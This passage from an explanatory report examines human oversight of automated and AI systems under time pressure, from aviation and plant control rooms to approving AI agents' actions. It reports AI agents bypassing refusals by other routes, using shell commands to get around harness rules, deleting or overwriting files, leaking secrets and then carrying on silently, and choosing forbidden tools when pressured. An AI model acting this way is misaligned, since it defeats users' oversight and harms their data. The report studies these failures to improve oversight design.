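Because Boeing assumed pilots would respond, it classed unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The category determines how strict the safety requirements are. A more severe classification might have led Boeing to require two sensors to agree, a protection that would have worked without any response from the crew. Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, quoted by Flight Safety Foundation, described a "gap" between the certification assumptions and what these crews experienced.

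The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a failure could produce, and that regulators develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots. It also called for diagnostic tools that direct a crew to the most urgent action. An AI adviser might do that well, but if it reads the same faulty sensor, it could add another mistaken alert without indicating any uncertainty.

### What regulators require

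Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

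These provisions cover four of the five premises fairly directly, but cover the fifth, time, only by implication. The law does not specify how much time an overseer must have to respond or what share of errors they must catch. Mitchell and colleagues similarly object that governance frameworks list what overseers must do but include little about whether they realistically can. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also requires two people to verify a match separately. The value of the second check depends on whether that person looks at anything the first did not.

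The obligations don't apply until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. The National Law Review gives these dates in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

In the United States, the NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023 to 2027 describes four levels of autonomy, from AI that assists a human decision to AI that decides with no human intervention. Under the plan, higher levels may need closer regulatory scrutiny. In 2024, the NRC and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint, nonbinding considerations for AI in nuclear applications. The older nuclear standard for operator actions is stricter about time than any of these documents, because a designer can't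 rely on an operator without showing that the operator has enough time to act. A regulator could reasonably apply the same test to a person who has to approve an AI system's protective action.

### Judgement, or someone to blame?

The best reason to keep people in control is that they can handle events nobody planned for. At Davis-Besse, the assistant shift supervisor brought an isolated pump back into service by a route no automatic system could have taken. On flight 1549, the captain started the auxiliary power unit long before he would have reached that step in the checklist. An AI system may also improvise, but its designers can't test it on events they haven't imagined, and its mistakes then may be stranger than a person's.

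Human control also matters for accountability. Someone has to be able to explain a decision and bear some responsibility if it was reckless. Some decisions also depend on values as much as on facts. The supervisor at Davis-Besse had to weigh days of contaminated cleanup against a risk to the reactor. Even if an AI system could estimate both more accurately, the people who would live with the result may have good reason to want a person to decide.

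Critics reply that a person with no real control can serve mainly to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the human operator absorbs the damage and protects the rest of the system, as the front of a car does in a crash. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at her phone. The NTSB found that she had failed to monitor the road and that Uber had inadequate measures against automation complacency. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

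She was at fault, but her employer had given her a job that decades of research suggest people do badly, and had recently cut the staff in each car from two to one. Holding her responsible did little to make the arrangement safer. Accountability is a good argument for human control only when the accountable person had the facts, time and power to act differently.

The arguments from novelty and values are less vulnerable to this criticism, but they don't support every kind of approval. People usually need time to think about an unforeseen event. They can often settle questions of value beforehand, as designers do when they choose the limit for an interlock, so human control doesn't require a person to press a button in the last few seconds. A reviewer with half an hour and independent evidence can offer judgement that the AI lacks, but can add little with only ten seconds and a summary.

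Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, has proposed that government agencies should have to show evidence that people can oversee an algorithm before relying on them to do so. Collecting that evidence takes time and money, and removing the reviewer in the meantime could make things worse, since a person who stops 48% of harmful actions is still useful. The danger is that a developer will count on the reviewer and release a less safe system. With this reviewer, an AI system that proposes harmful actions 1% of the time would carry them out about 0.5% of the time. If the developer instead releases a system that proposes them 3% of the time, about 1.6% will get through, which is worse than the original system with no reviewer.

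## Operators and AI sharing the work under time pressure

An operator working with an AI adviser in an emergency has to use its good advice and reject its bad advice, and both take time. The adviser may speed up diagnosis, which seems to suffer more than practised action when time is short. But it also gives the operator more to read, and an answer that a hurried person may accept without checking. Researchers have measured several of these effects, mostly with students and paid volunteers.

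### An AI adviser in a simulated formaldehyde plant

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) put 92 people in charge of a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and some were staff who knew the process. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23 and gave each group one more form of support than the group before it.

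- Group 1 had ordinary alarms and paper procedures.
- Group 2 had prioritised alarms, which filter out the less critical ones, and paper procedures.
- Group 3 had prioritised alarms and read the procedures on a screen.
- Group 4 had everything in group 3 plus an AI support system. It detected the fault early, described the possible consequences and gave a much shorter version of the procedure, adapted to the situation.

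All participants faced the same three scenarios. In the easiest, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed and the participant had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to switch to a backup that started slowly and regulate a pump to hold the tank's pressure in the meantime. The hardest scenario began with a cooling fault that only a field operator could repair. The participant had to spend 18 minutes keeping the reactor from overheating during a flood of alarms.

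The AI support clearly helped in the two easier scenarios. Compared with group 3, group 4 reacted sooner, recovered the tank pressure faster and had fewer alarms. In the nitrogen failure, group 4 also set the pump more accurately and had less serious outcomes. Task failure rates did not differ significantly between the groups in either scenario, so the benefits were mainly faster responses and less severe problems.

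In the alarm flood, the AI support made no significant difference except that group 4 acknowledged more alarms. Amazu and colleagues estimated each group's chance of success with two statistical models. The results were consistent for the nitrogen failure, but the ranking of the groups in the alarm flood depended on the model.

| Group | Nitrogen failure, Bayesian network | Nitrogen failure, logistic regression | Alarm flood, Bayesian network | Alarm flood, logistic regression |
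|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: ordinary alarms, paper | 69% | 79% | 22% | 31% |
| 2: prioritised alarms, paper | 87% | 84% | 52% | 38% |
| 3: prioritised alarms, screen | 86% | 87% | 36% | 43% |
| 4: as group 3, plus AI | 91% | 89% | 31% | 45% |

Prioritised alarms with paper procedures did best in the flood according to the Bayesian network, which is the result Amazu and colleagues stress, but the AI group did best according to the regression. The regression uses a single coefficient for the four groups, treating them as points from 1 to 4 on a scale, so it is poorly suited to showing that group 2 beat groups 3 and 4. This is a reason to prefer the Bayesian network here, but a weak one, because the network was also based on data from only 87 people.

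In direct comparisons of failure rates during the flood, only prioritising the alarms reduced failures significantly (*P* = 0.034). Moving the procedures to a screen did not change them significantly, and neither did adding the AI. The researchers compared only neighbouring groups, so they did not test group 2 against group 4. If 52% and 31% were simple shares of the 23 and 21 people analysed, the gap would be about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The experiment gives good evidence that prioritising alarms helps in a flood, but little evidence that the AI helps or harms.

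The design also can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the screen. Nobody had AI support with paper procedures, so if reading from a screen is harder during an alarm flood, group 4 had that handicap too. The design can't isolate the effect of the flood either, because the hardest scenario also took place in a different part of the plant, had a different definition of success and involved a fault that people had to hold out against but could not repair. Everyone had the same 18 minutes, so the experiment did not vary time pressure. A fairer test would compare people with and without AI support on both paper and screen procedures, and run the same fault with many alarms and with few.

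The number of alarms was the Bayesian network's best predictor of failure, while how quickly people first took manual control did not help predict it. These results bear on what an AI could usefully do, and they fit what happened at the Milford Haven refinery, where the operators were overloaded long before they were short of time. But more alarms may be a result of failing as well as a cause, since a worsening plant sets off more of them.

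The network predicted success or failure correctly in 89.5% of cases, and Amazu and colleagues suggest that such a model could warn of trouble in real time. A model that always predicted success would have been right about 72% of the time on the same test data. The network also used counts from the whole scenario, so researchers would still have to show that it can give a warning early enough to act on.

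### Accepting advice in a hurry

To isolate the effect of time pressure, researchers have to vary it while keeping the task the same. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) invented a task that anyone could learn. Participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. In the main experiment, 316 online volunteers worked for 20 minutes each. Half saw two timers, one for the whole session and one showing a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien.

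Some participants had no help. Others saw an AI recommendation with a short explanation, either before they answered or after they gave an initial answer, which they could change. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one the other 20%. The researchers defined over-reliance as the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that participants followed.

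| Help | Timers | Accuracy | Seconds per alien | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 66% | 86 | – |
| None | Yes | 51% | 44 | – |
| Advice first | No | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| Advice first | Yes | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first | No | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Own answer first | Yes | 76% | 55 | 44% |

When the advice came first, the timers raised over-reliance from 41% to 59%, but accuracy hardly fell. People accepted more bad recommendations but also more good ones, and the effects on accuracy roughly cancelled out. If the AI had been wrong more often, the same increase in acceptance would have lowered accuracy more.

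The better arrangement depends on the job. Under the timers, someone who saw the advice first would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes, and someone who answered before seeing it would treat about 22, with nearly the same accuracy. An emergency department with a long queue might reasonably choose the faster method. A control room crew usually has one serious fault to diagnose, so taking 14 seconds longer matters little if it makes them less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

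An earlier experiment by the same team, in which 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, found no significant rise in over-reliance. After working with timers, people kept up the faster pace in the blocks without them. Habits learned under time pressure may therefore last into calmer work, which would be a problem for operators who train with an AI adviser only in fast emergency drills.

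People also differed in how much they over-relied on the AI, and those who did so in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second. Swaroop and colleagues found that the less reliant half of the participants did better than either the AI alone or people without help, while the more reliant half did not beat the AI. On hard puzzles under time pressure, having to answer before seeing the AI's advice raised the more reliant group's accuracy from 55% to 70%. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a system could vary the order of advice for different users.

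A good aid can offset much of the harm of time pressure. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had people look for target letters in a simulated medical image. Having less time made people worse at telling targets from background when they worked without help, but not when they had a highly reliable aid. But people also searched less of the image, and the person and the aid together always did worse than the aid alone.

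Time pressure can even improve the joint performance of operators and automation. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 experiment by Stephen Rice and David Keller in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Hurried people followed the aid and did as well as it would have alone, or better. The paper, a follow-up to that experiment, found limits to this benefit, as its title suggests.

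Simple arithmetic shows how hurry can help. Suppose an aid is right with probability *r* and a person working alone with probability *p*. The person follows the aid in a share *f* of cases, without being able to tell which cases those should be, and otherwise decides alone. The chance of a correct result is:

*fr* + (1 − *f*)*p*

| | Unhurried (*f* = 0.7, *p* = 0.8) | Hurried (*f* = 0.9, *p* = 0.7) |
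|---|---|---|
| Aid right 95% of the time | 90.5% | 92.5% |
| Aid right 60% of the time | 66% | 61% |

The person performs worse under time pressure in both rows. With the better aid, the joint result still improves because the person interferes less. With the poorer aid, the person gives up useful judgement. An operator needs to know how reliable the aid is in the current event, and a reliability figure from routine operation may be badly wrong for a rare accident with failed sensors.

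People who ask a computer for more help may not be thinking any worse. *Effects of Time Pressure* reports an experiment in which people matched missiles to missions with an automated planning tool. Under time pressure they used the tool significantly more often, but the researchers did not find a significant change in how they approached the problem.

### Time before the advice and time after it

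A designer who can give an operator one more minute can add it before the operator's first answer or after the AI's suggestion. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) varied these two periods separately in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants worked on spatial puzzles and estimated quantities. For each task, they gave an answer, saw an AI suggestion and then gave a final answer.

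People were more likely to follow the suggestion when they had more time after it, while the effect of time before it depended on the task. The first result is surprising if time pressure simply makes people rely on a machine, and it conflicts with the summary in Hou and colleagues, who report that enough time after AI advice lowers blind adherence to it.

Anchoring can explain much of the difference. People tend to start from the first answer and adjust away from it, which takes time and effort. Suppose an operator thinks a tank will overflow in 10 minutes, while an AI adviser estimates 20. With plenty of time, the operator settles on 15. A hurried operator adjusts by only two minutes, settling on 12 if their own estimate came first or 18 if the AI's did.

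| First figure | Settles on, with ample time | Settles on, in a hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's own (10 minutes) | 15 minutes | 12 minutes |
| AI's (20 minutes) | 15 minutes | 18 minutes |

Time pressure therefore weakens the AI's influence when the operator answers before seeing the advice, as in the experiment by Cao and colleagues, and strengthens it when the advice comes first. The second effect matches the rise in over-reliance among the alien doctors who saw the advice first. Neither order is always safer, because a hurried operator who has already answered wrongly will disregard correct advice.

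Anchoring doesn't explain all the results. Among the alien doctors who answered before seeing the AI's advice, over-reliance rose slightly under the timers, from 36% to 44%, although anchoring predicts a fall. The timers also left less time for the first answer, so people may have had a weaker answer to defend. Time before the advice lets a person form their own answer, which they can compare with the advice if they also have time afterward. An operator who has time only afterward may have nothing to compare the advice with except the AI's own reasons for it.

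An experiment with a much longer task also found that the best time for AI help depends on how much time people have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), Jiayin Zhi and colleagues at the University of Chicago asked people to write an argumentative essay from a set of documents. People in pilot studies took about 20 minutes on average, according to Fu's article for the university. The researchers allowed participants either 10 or 30 minutes, so the ratio of time required to time available was about 2 or 0.67. Participants could use a language model throughout, only in the first third of the time, only in the last third, or not at all.

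With 10 minutes, people who had the model from the start wrote better essays. With 30 minutes, those who began alone tended to do better, although the paper reports this as a trend. A possible explanation from the logs is that people who started alone used the extra time to find many more arguments of their own, while those who started with the model added hardly any beyond what it had given them.

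The result transfers only loosely to a control room, because an essay has no single right answer and a bad one hurts nobody. It does suggest that more time won't restore an operator's independent judgement if the adviser's diagnosis is already on the screen. Hou and colleagues describe a related concern in emergency medicine, that step-by-step recommendations can weaken a clinician's sense of where the patient's condition is heading. An operator who is given only the next step may follow it correctly and still be unprepared for the step after that.

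### What advice does to the worked example

Some of these effects raise the probability of failure and others lower it. The earlier cooling-water example can show their net effect. In that example, the crew had 20 minutes and took 14 on average, with a standard deviation of 4. The chance of an error (P<sub>c</sub>) was 0.01 and the chance of running out of time (P<sub>t</sub>) was 0.067, which gave an HEP of 0.076.

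If AI advice cuts the average to 10 minutes and the spread stays the same, the deadline is (20 − 10)/4, or 2.5, standard deviations above the average, and P<sub>t</sub> falls to 0.006. The HEP then falls to 0.016 if P<sub>c</sub> stays at 0.01. But if the advice raises P<sub>c</sub> to about 0.07, the HEP returns to 0.076, its value without the advice.

Whether P<sub>c</sub> rises that far depends on how often the advice is wrong (*w*) and how often operators follow wrong advice (*f*). If following it always defeats the action, then approximately:

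P<sub>c</sub> = 0.01 + 0.99*wf*

The alien experiment's rate of 59% for hurried people who see the advice first is a rough stand-in for *f*. At that rate, the gain disappears when the advice is wrong about one time in ten. At the unhurried rate of 41%, it disappears when the advice is wrong about one time in seven.

The designer could also make the crew record their own diagnosis before the advice appears. Suppose this uses up two of the four minutes saved, so the average is 12 minutes and P<sub>t</sub> is 0.023, but lowers *f* to 44%.

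| How often the advice is wrong | HEP, advice first | HEP, own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.016 | 0.033 |
| 5% | 0.045 | 0.054 |
| 10% | 0.074 | 0.075 |
| 20% | 0.132 | 0.118 |

Without an adviser, the HEP is 0.076. On these assumptions, showing the advice first is better if it is wrong less than about 10% of the time. Above that, recording a diagnosis first is better, but having no adviser is better still. Recording a diagnosis first is worth the delay only if something reduces the error the delay adds or improves the crew's own diagnosis. With 40 minutes available instead of 20, for instance, a two-minute delay would barely raise the HEP, and recording a diagnosis first would be better whenever the advice could be wrong.

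The least well-supported number here is *f*. It comes from members of the public solving puzzles, and it includes cases in which people accepted an inferior medicine that would still have worked. None of these experiments tested AI advice on licensed operators, who know their plant and might reject more bad advice. The licensed crews Jamieson and Skraaning studied seemed to keep their skills under ordinary automation, but French crews tended to accept their computer's choice of procedure when in doubt. A simulator study could measure *f* directly by running many exercises with licensed crews, under short and long deadlines, and giving wrong advice in a few of them.

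The four-minute saving also needs evidence. Xiao and colleagues model the time for an action on a digital panel as the sum of searching the screen, thinking, moving the cursor and interacting with the software. Similar names on the screen lengthen the thinking time because the operator has to tell them apart. An adviser that highlights the right control could shorten the search and prevent some of that confusion, but it wouldn't shorten a field operator's walk to a valve. If most of the 14 minutes is spent on work outside the control room, even a perfect diagnosis might save only one or two minutes.

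### When the AI carries out the procedure

An AI executor can finish most steps long before a person would have read them, so the question is how reliably it completes a long procedure. The evidence on this comes mainly from language models doing office work rather than running plants.

*SOP-Bench* (Nandi et al., 2025) tested AI agents on more than 1,800 tasks based on standard operating procedures from ten industries. Two common agent designs completed 27% and 48% of the tasks on average. When agents had many more software tools than a procedure needed, they chose wrong ones almost every time. In a plant, that would resemble operating the wrong valve. The success rates don't show how many failures came from skipped steps or from steps done in the wrong order.

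Omissions appear more clearly in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), by Daniel Jaroslawicz and colleagues. They asked models to write a business report that included a list of required keywords. With 500 keywords, the best model included only 68% of them. As the list grew, models mostly failed by leaving words out, and they tended to favour words near the start of the list. This shows that a model can omit an instruction that is still in its prompt, although a keyword list differs from a procedure because the order doesn't matter and nothing changes between one item and the next.

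Small improvements in each step matter a great deal over a long procedure. If a model gets each step right with probability *q*, independently of the others, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of no error is:

ln(0.5) / ln(*q*)

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without error, while one that is right 99.9% of the time has the same chance of completing 693. A five-step test would barely distinguish the two models, since they would complete it without error 95% and 99.5% of the time.

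However, the steps are not always independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Akshit Sinha and colleagues, September 2025) separates carrying out a plan from making one. The researchers gave each model a table of words and numbers. At each turn, the model had to look up certain words and add their numbers to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure was a failure of execution.

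Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer mistakes. The more mistakes it contained, the more likely the model was to get the next step wrong, an effect they call self-conditioning. Long records lowered accuracy even without mistakes, but mistakes lowered it further. Self-conditioning persisted in larger models but was largely absent in models that reasoned at length before answering.

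Self-conditioning has a mostly superficial resemblance to the doubling rule for people under stress. That rule applies when a person knows that an attempt has failed and tries again with little time left. Self-conditioning can happen without awareness of failure or a deadline, and the later error can be in a different step. A likely cause is that a language model learns to continue text in keeping with what came before, so a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

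Suppose an executor has a 1% chance of error at each step of a 50-step procedure and makes its first error at step 10. If the rate stays at 1%, it has a 33% chance of making another error in the remaining 40 steps. If the first error raises the rate to 5%, that chance is 87%. The 5% is only an illustration, but the comparison shows why catching the first error matters so much.

The difference in cause also changes the remedy. A person who is failing under stress may need a colleague to take over. For a model, software can delete the faulty turns from its context or start a new session from a verified record of the plant's state. Retrying with the failed attempt still in context may work less well. The verified record must come from instrument readings, because a summary by the same model could repeat the mistake.

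These measurements are from 2025 models, and their error rates are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The reasoning models of 2025 already resisted self-conditioning, but a current executor may still suffer from it, especially if the system's operator has turned reasoning down to save time. Newer agents can also repair some of their own damage, as they did in most of Zhong and colleagues' file tests. The relevant test for a plant is to insert errors halfway through a long procedure and measure how many of the remaining steps the current model gets right.

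### Telling a model that time is short

Time pressure on a language model can take two forms, though the model doesn't feel a deadline. The system may have to answer sooner, which limits how much it can compute, or someone may write in the instructions that time is short.

Less computation tends to reduce accuracy. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, controlled how long a model reasoned about mathematics problems by cutting its reasoning off or making it continue. Extra reasoning raised the model's score on a set of competition problems from 50% to 57%. People show a similar trade-off between speed and accuracy. In both cases, the designer can improve accuracy by allowing more time, until the extra time stops helping.

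Telling an agent about a deadline, by contrast, does not change the computation available to it. *PropensityBench* (Udari Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a task, a permitted tool and a dangerous tool that they were told not to use. It then put increasing pressure on them to finish, with shrinking deadlines as one of six kinds of pressure. Across about a dozen models, agents chose the forbidden tool in about 19% of scenarios without pressure and about 47% with it.

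Those averages combine all six kinds, so they don't give the effect of deadlines alone. The test also measured forbidden shortcuts rather than skipped or misordered steps. Even so, the result suggests that an operator who types "hurry, we have three minutes" to an AI executor may gain no speed and make a shortcut more likely. It would be safer to give the deadline to the scheduling software and have it determine which procedure still fits in the time left.

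### The same error from a different cause

A skipped step might look the same in a plant's records whether a person or a model skipped it. But a remedy that works on people will work on a model only if it acts on something people and the model share.

| In people | Similar behaviour in a language model | How far the cause is shared |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the current step fades after an interruption | Repeating or omitting a step | Little. Text in the model's context does not fade, but the software may remove or condense it |
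| Stress narrows attention to a few cues | Overlooking a relevant reading | No known counterpart to arousal. A long and cluttered context can have a similar result |
| A hurried person decides on less evidence | More errors after less reasoning | Partly. Both do less processing before they answer |
| Failure under stress makes the next failure more likely | Mistakes in the record make later mistakes more likely | Little. One depends on stress, the other on the text |
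| People knowingly skip checks to save time | Taking a forbidden shortcut after being told to hurry | Unclear. The model may be imitating how people write about deadlines |
| Fatigue and boredom reduce vigilance | Lower accuracy late in a long session | Little. A fresh session removes it, while a tired person needs rest |

Some remedies for human error also apply to an AI executor, though training it to stay calm would be pointless. A separate program can track a model's place in a procedure, as workers do by circling and slashing the steps. It can also withhold step 12 until the plant's instruments show that step 11 is done, which makes it harder to do steps out of order. Breaking a long procedure into short sections should help both people and models, by limiting the load on a person's memory and keeping a model's context short.

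Other errors have a cause that affects both the operator and the AI, because it lies in the plant. At Milford Haven, a model could have read all 275 alarms in seconds, so it need not have been overloaded as the two operators were. But the control system showed the closed valve as open, and a model that relied on that indication would have been as wrong as the operators. An AI adviser would have been most useful if it had compared the flows into and out of the column early in the morning, when the operators still had hours to act.

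## Approving the actions of AI agents

Outside the control room, people already use AI agents to edit files, send messages and spend money. Many of these agents ask for approval before they act, which puts a person in the loop for each of those actions. The protection this gives depends on how closely that person can read each request while doing their own work.

### From proposed action to click

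An agent consists of a language model and a program around it, called a harness, that carries out what the model asks for. Zhong and colleagues describe the cycle in coding agents, which write and test software on the user's own computer:

1. The model proposes an action, such as running the command that builds a program.
2. The harness compares the action with its rules, which may allow it, block it or require approval.
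3. If the rules require approval, the harness pauses and shows the person the command or a summary of it.
4. The person allows or refuses it. The harness either runs the command and returns the result to the model, or tells the model about the refusal.
5. The model proposes its next action.

A session may go through this cycle hundreds of times.

The command in step 3 often leaves out what the person needs to know. Suppose an attacker has tampered with an outside package included in the program being built. The build command will run the attacker's code, which reads the user's secret login key. The request shows only an ordinary build command, so someone who reads all of it would still approve.

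Refusing can be ambiguous too. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether the new route was consistent with the refusals. Someone who refuses to let an agent open a password file may mean "not that file" or "do nothing that needs my password", but can't specify which with a single button.

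### Seventy-five minutes of attention per hour

If an agent makes 100 requests an hour and each takes 45 seconds to judge properly, the person approving them needs 75 minutes to review each hour's requests. The ratio of time required to time available is 1.25, so the reviewer is short of time even though there is no emergency.

A single agent that pauses for approval has to wait for its user, so the shortage of review time delays the job. If the 100 actions take the agent an hour, careful review extends the job to two and a quarter hours. Spending nine seconds on each request cuts this to an hour and a quarter, and approving everything unread cuts it to an hour. People use agents to save time, so they have a reason to hurry even without a deadline. When several agents work at once, requests also pile up.

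According to Anthropic's article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Anthropic also reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, or four hours a day over a five-day week. At 200 requests a day, that would be 50 an hour, and spending 45 seconds on each would take up more than half of the person's time. One of the practitioners complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds". At that rate, spending 45 seconds on each request would bring the work almost to a halt.

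### Yan's experiment with three permission designs

Asking for approval less often seems an obvious remedy, because it leaves more time for each request. Yan ran a relevant experiment in August 2026, in which 113 people who did not work in software each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted the same 18 actions for everyone. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the task: calling the airport, buying travel insurance and a lounge pass, deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions and private messages, and announcing the trip in public.

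Each participant used one of three designs:

- With per-action approval, they allowed or refused all 18 actions.
- With automated review, a language model had judged the actions beforehand. It let eight through and passed ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
- With user-written rules, participants decided in advance whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data. Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran without a request.

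| | Per-action approval | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time per request | 7.9 seconds | 12.0 seconds | 9.0 seconds |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| All overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

After statistical adjustment, user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 percentage points less than automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules did not reliably save time, because writing them took about half a minute.

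The rules gave little protection mainly because participants left most decisions open, choosing "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when asked, and 15 had run automatically. Every attempt to read private data was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked no legitimate requests. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose to be asked about these attempts, and they approved 32 of the 46 requests that followed. Participants also approved 24 of the 56 overreach requests that matched an example to which they had earlier answered "never".

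These results are evidence against the claim that people scrutinize requests better when they receive fewer of them. Participants with automated review received just over half as many requests as those who had to approve every action themselves, and they spent about 50% longer on each one. Most of the requests they saw were overreach, but they still approved overreach at least as often as the other group.

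The approval rates in the table are not quite comparable, because people who chose "never" for a category did not see its requests, which left more permissive people to answer them. This can't explain the overall result, which counts all seven overreach actions for everyone. People with their own rules may have approved more because they assumed that a request had already passed some check, but Yan's data do not show the reason.

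Approving overreach isn't always a mistake, since a traveller may be glad of the insurance. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport, but the pattern remains without that request: people approved 32% of the other overreach requests with per-action approval, 40% with automated review and 61% with their own rules. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writers later than the other participants, but excluding them still left a 25-point gap between rule-writing and per-action approval. The larger limitation is that nobody's money or data was at stake, and the study took about 11 minutes, which is too short to show how months of requests affect people.

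### How people handle requests at work

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 107 practitioners answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Deadlines also made people less careful. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said "I'm not going to read anything". But 77% said they look harder when a request would let an agent write, delete or gain higher privileges. All of this is self-reported, and people may overestimate their own care.

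According to Anthropic's records, its users approve 97% of requests. This does not by itself show careless review, because if 97% of the requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve the same share. It is more revealing that 62% of users have at some point switched the requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with requests switched off.

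People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, a share that rises to over 40% by a user's 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

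That is only partly convincing. The interruptions show that some people are watching the agent, but they most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections, or because the agent was slow or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons. People who keep using a tool for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

The 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected show some of what gets past every kind of control. In the 207 that involved real or demonstrated harm, agents mostly overwrote files (44%), deleted them (39%) or leaked secrets (17%). Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved a loss that nobody could fully repair. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, so a user who relied on the agent's account would have had no warning.

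Approval was only one of the controls in these cases. In 77 of the 290 reports, for example, an agent could use a shell command to get around a rule that covered only the harness's built-in tools. Public reports also can't show how often approval fails.

### How much of the problem is fatigue?

Approval fatigue means that a person checks requests less carefully as they answer more of them. Many discussions of AI agents assume it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes it to a lot of clicking, while Zhong et al. and Mitchell et al. cite other work for it. A high approval rate doesn't establish fatigue, and neither does Yan's experiment, in which nobody answered more than 18 requests.

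Anthropic has since measured a decline in how often people refuse dangerous commands as a session goes on. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Testers refused the command only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

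Fatigue might explain the fall in detection from 17% to 5%, but it doesn't explain well the 83% that testers missed early on, before they had much chance to tire. They may have hurried, failed to understand the command, or brought the habit of clicking from earlier work. If so, cutting the number of requests might at best bring detection back to about 17%.

Even the fall may have another cause. Anthropic does not report randomizing the position of the dangerous command, and the testers who reached 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest. The testers also had none of their own files to protect. Anthropic published these figures to support a change to its product, so an independent replication would be valuable.

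If software learns from repeated approvals, it matters why people gave them. Yan suggests that an agent could detect repeated approvals of similar actions, such as sending messages to the same recipient, and propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm. Salerno and colleagues warn that people may have kept approving because they were tired or in a hurry, rather than because they wanted the action every time. Asking users to confirm the rule helps only if they read that request more carefully than the ones the rule would replace.

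### Showing consequences instead of commands

A person may approve a harmful action because nothing in the request reveals the harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows where the data came from.

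The researchers built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file without relying on what the agent reports. Its display shows the user's original limits and indicates that the attachment contains raw invoice rows. They compared this display with three others, using 80 volunteers who each made 12 decisions. Half of the requests were harmful.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Time for 100 requests |
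|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | 27 minutes |
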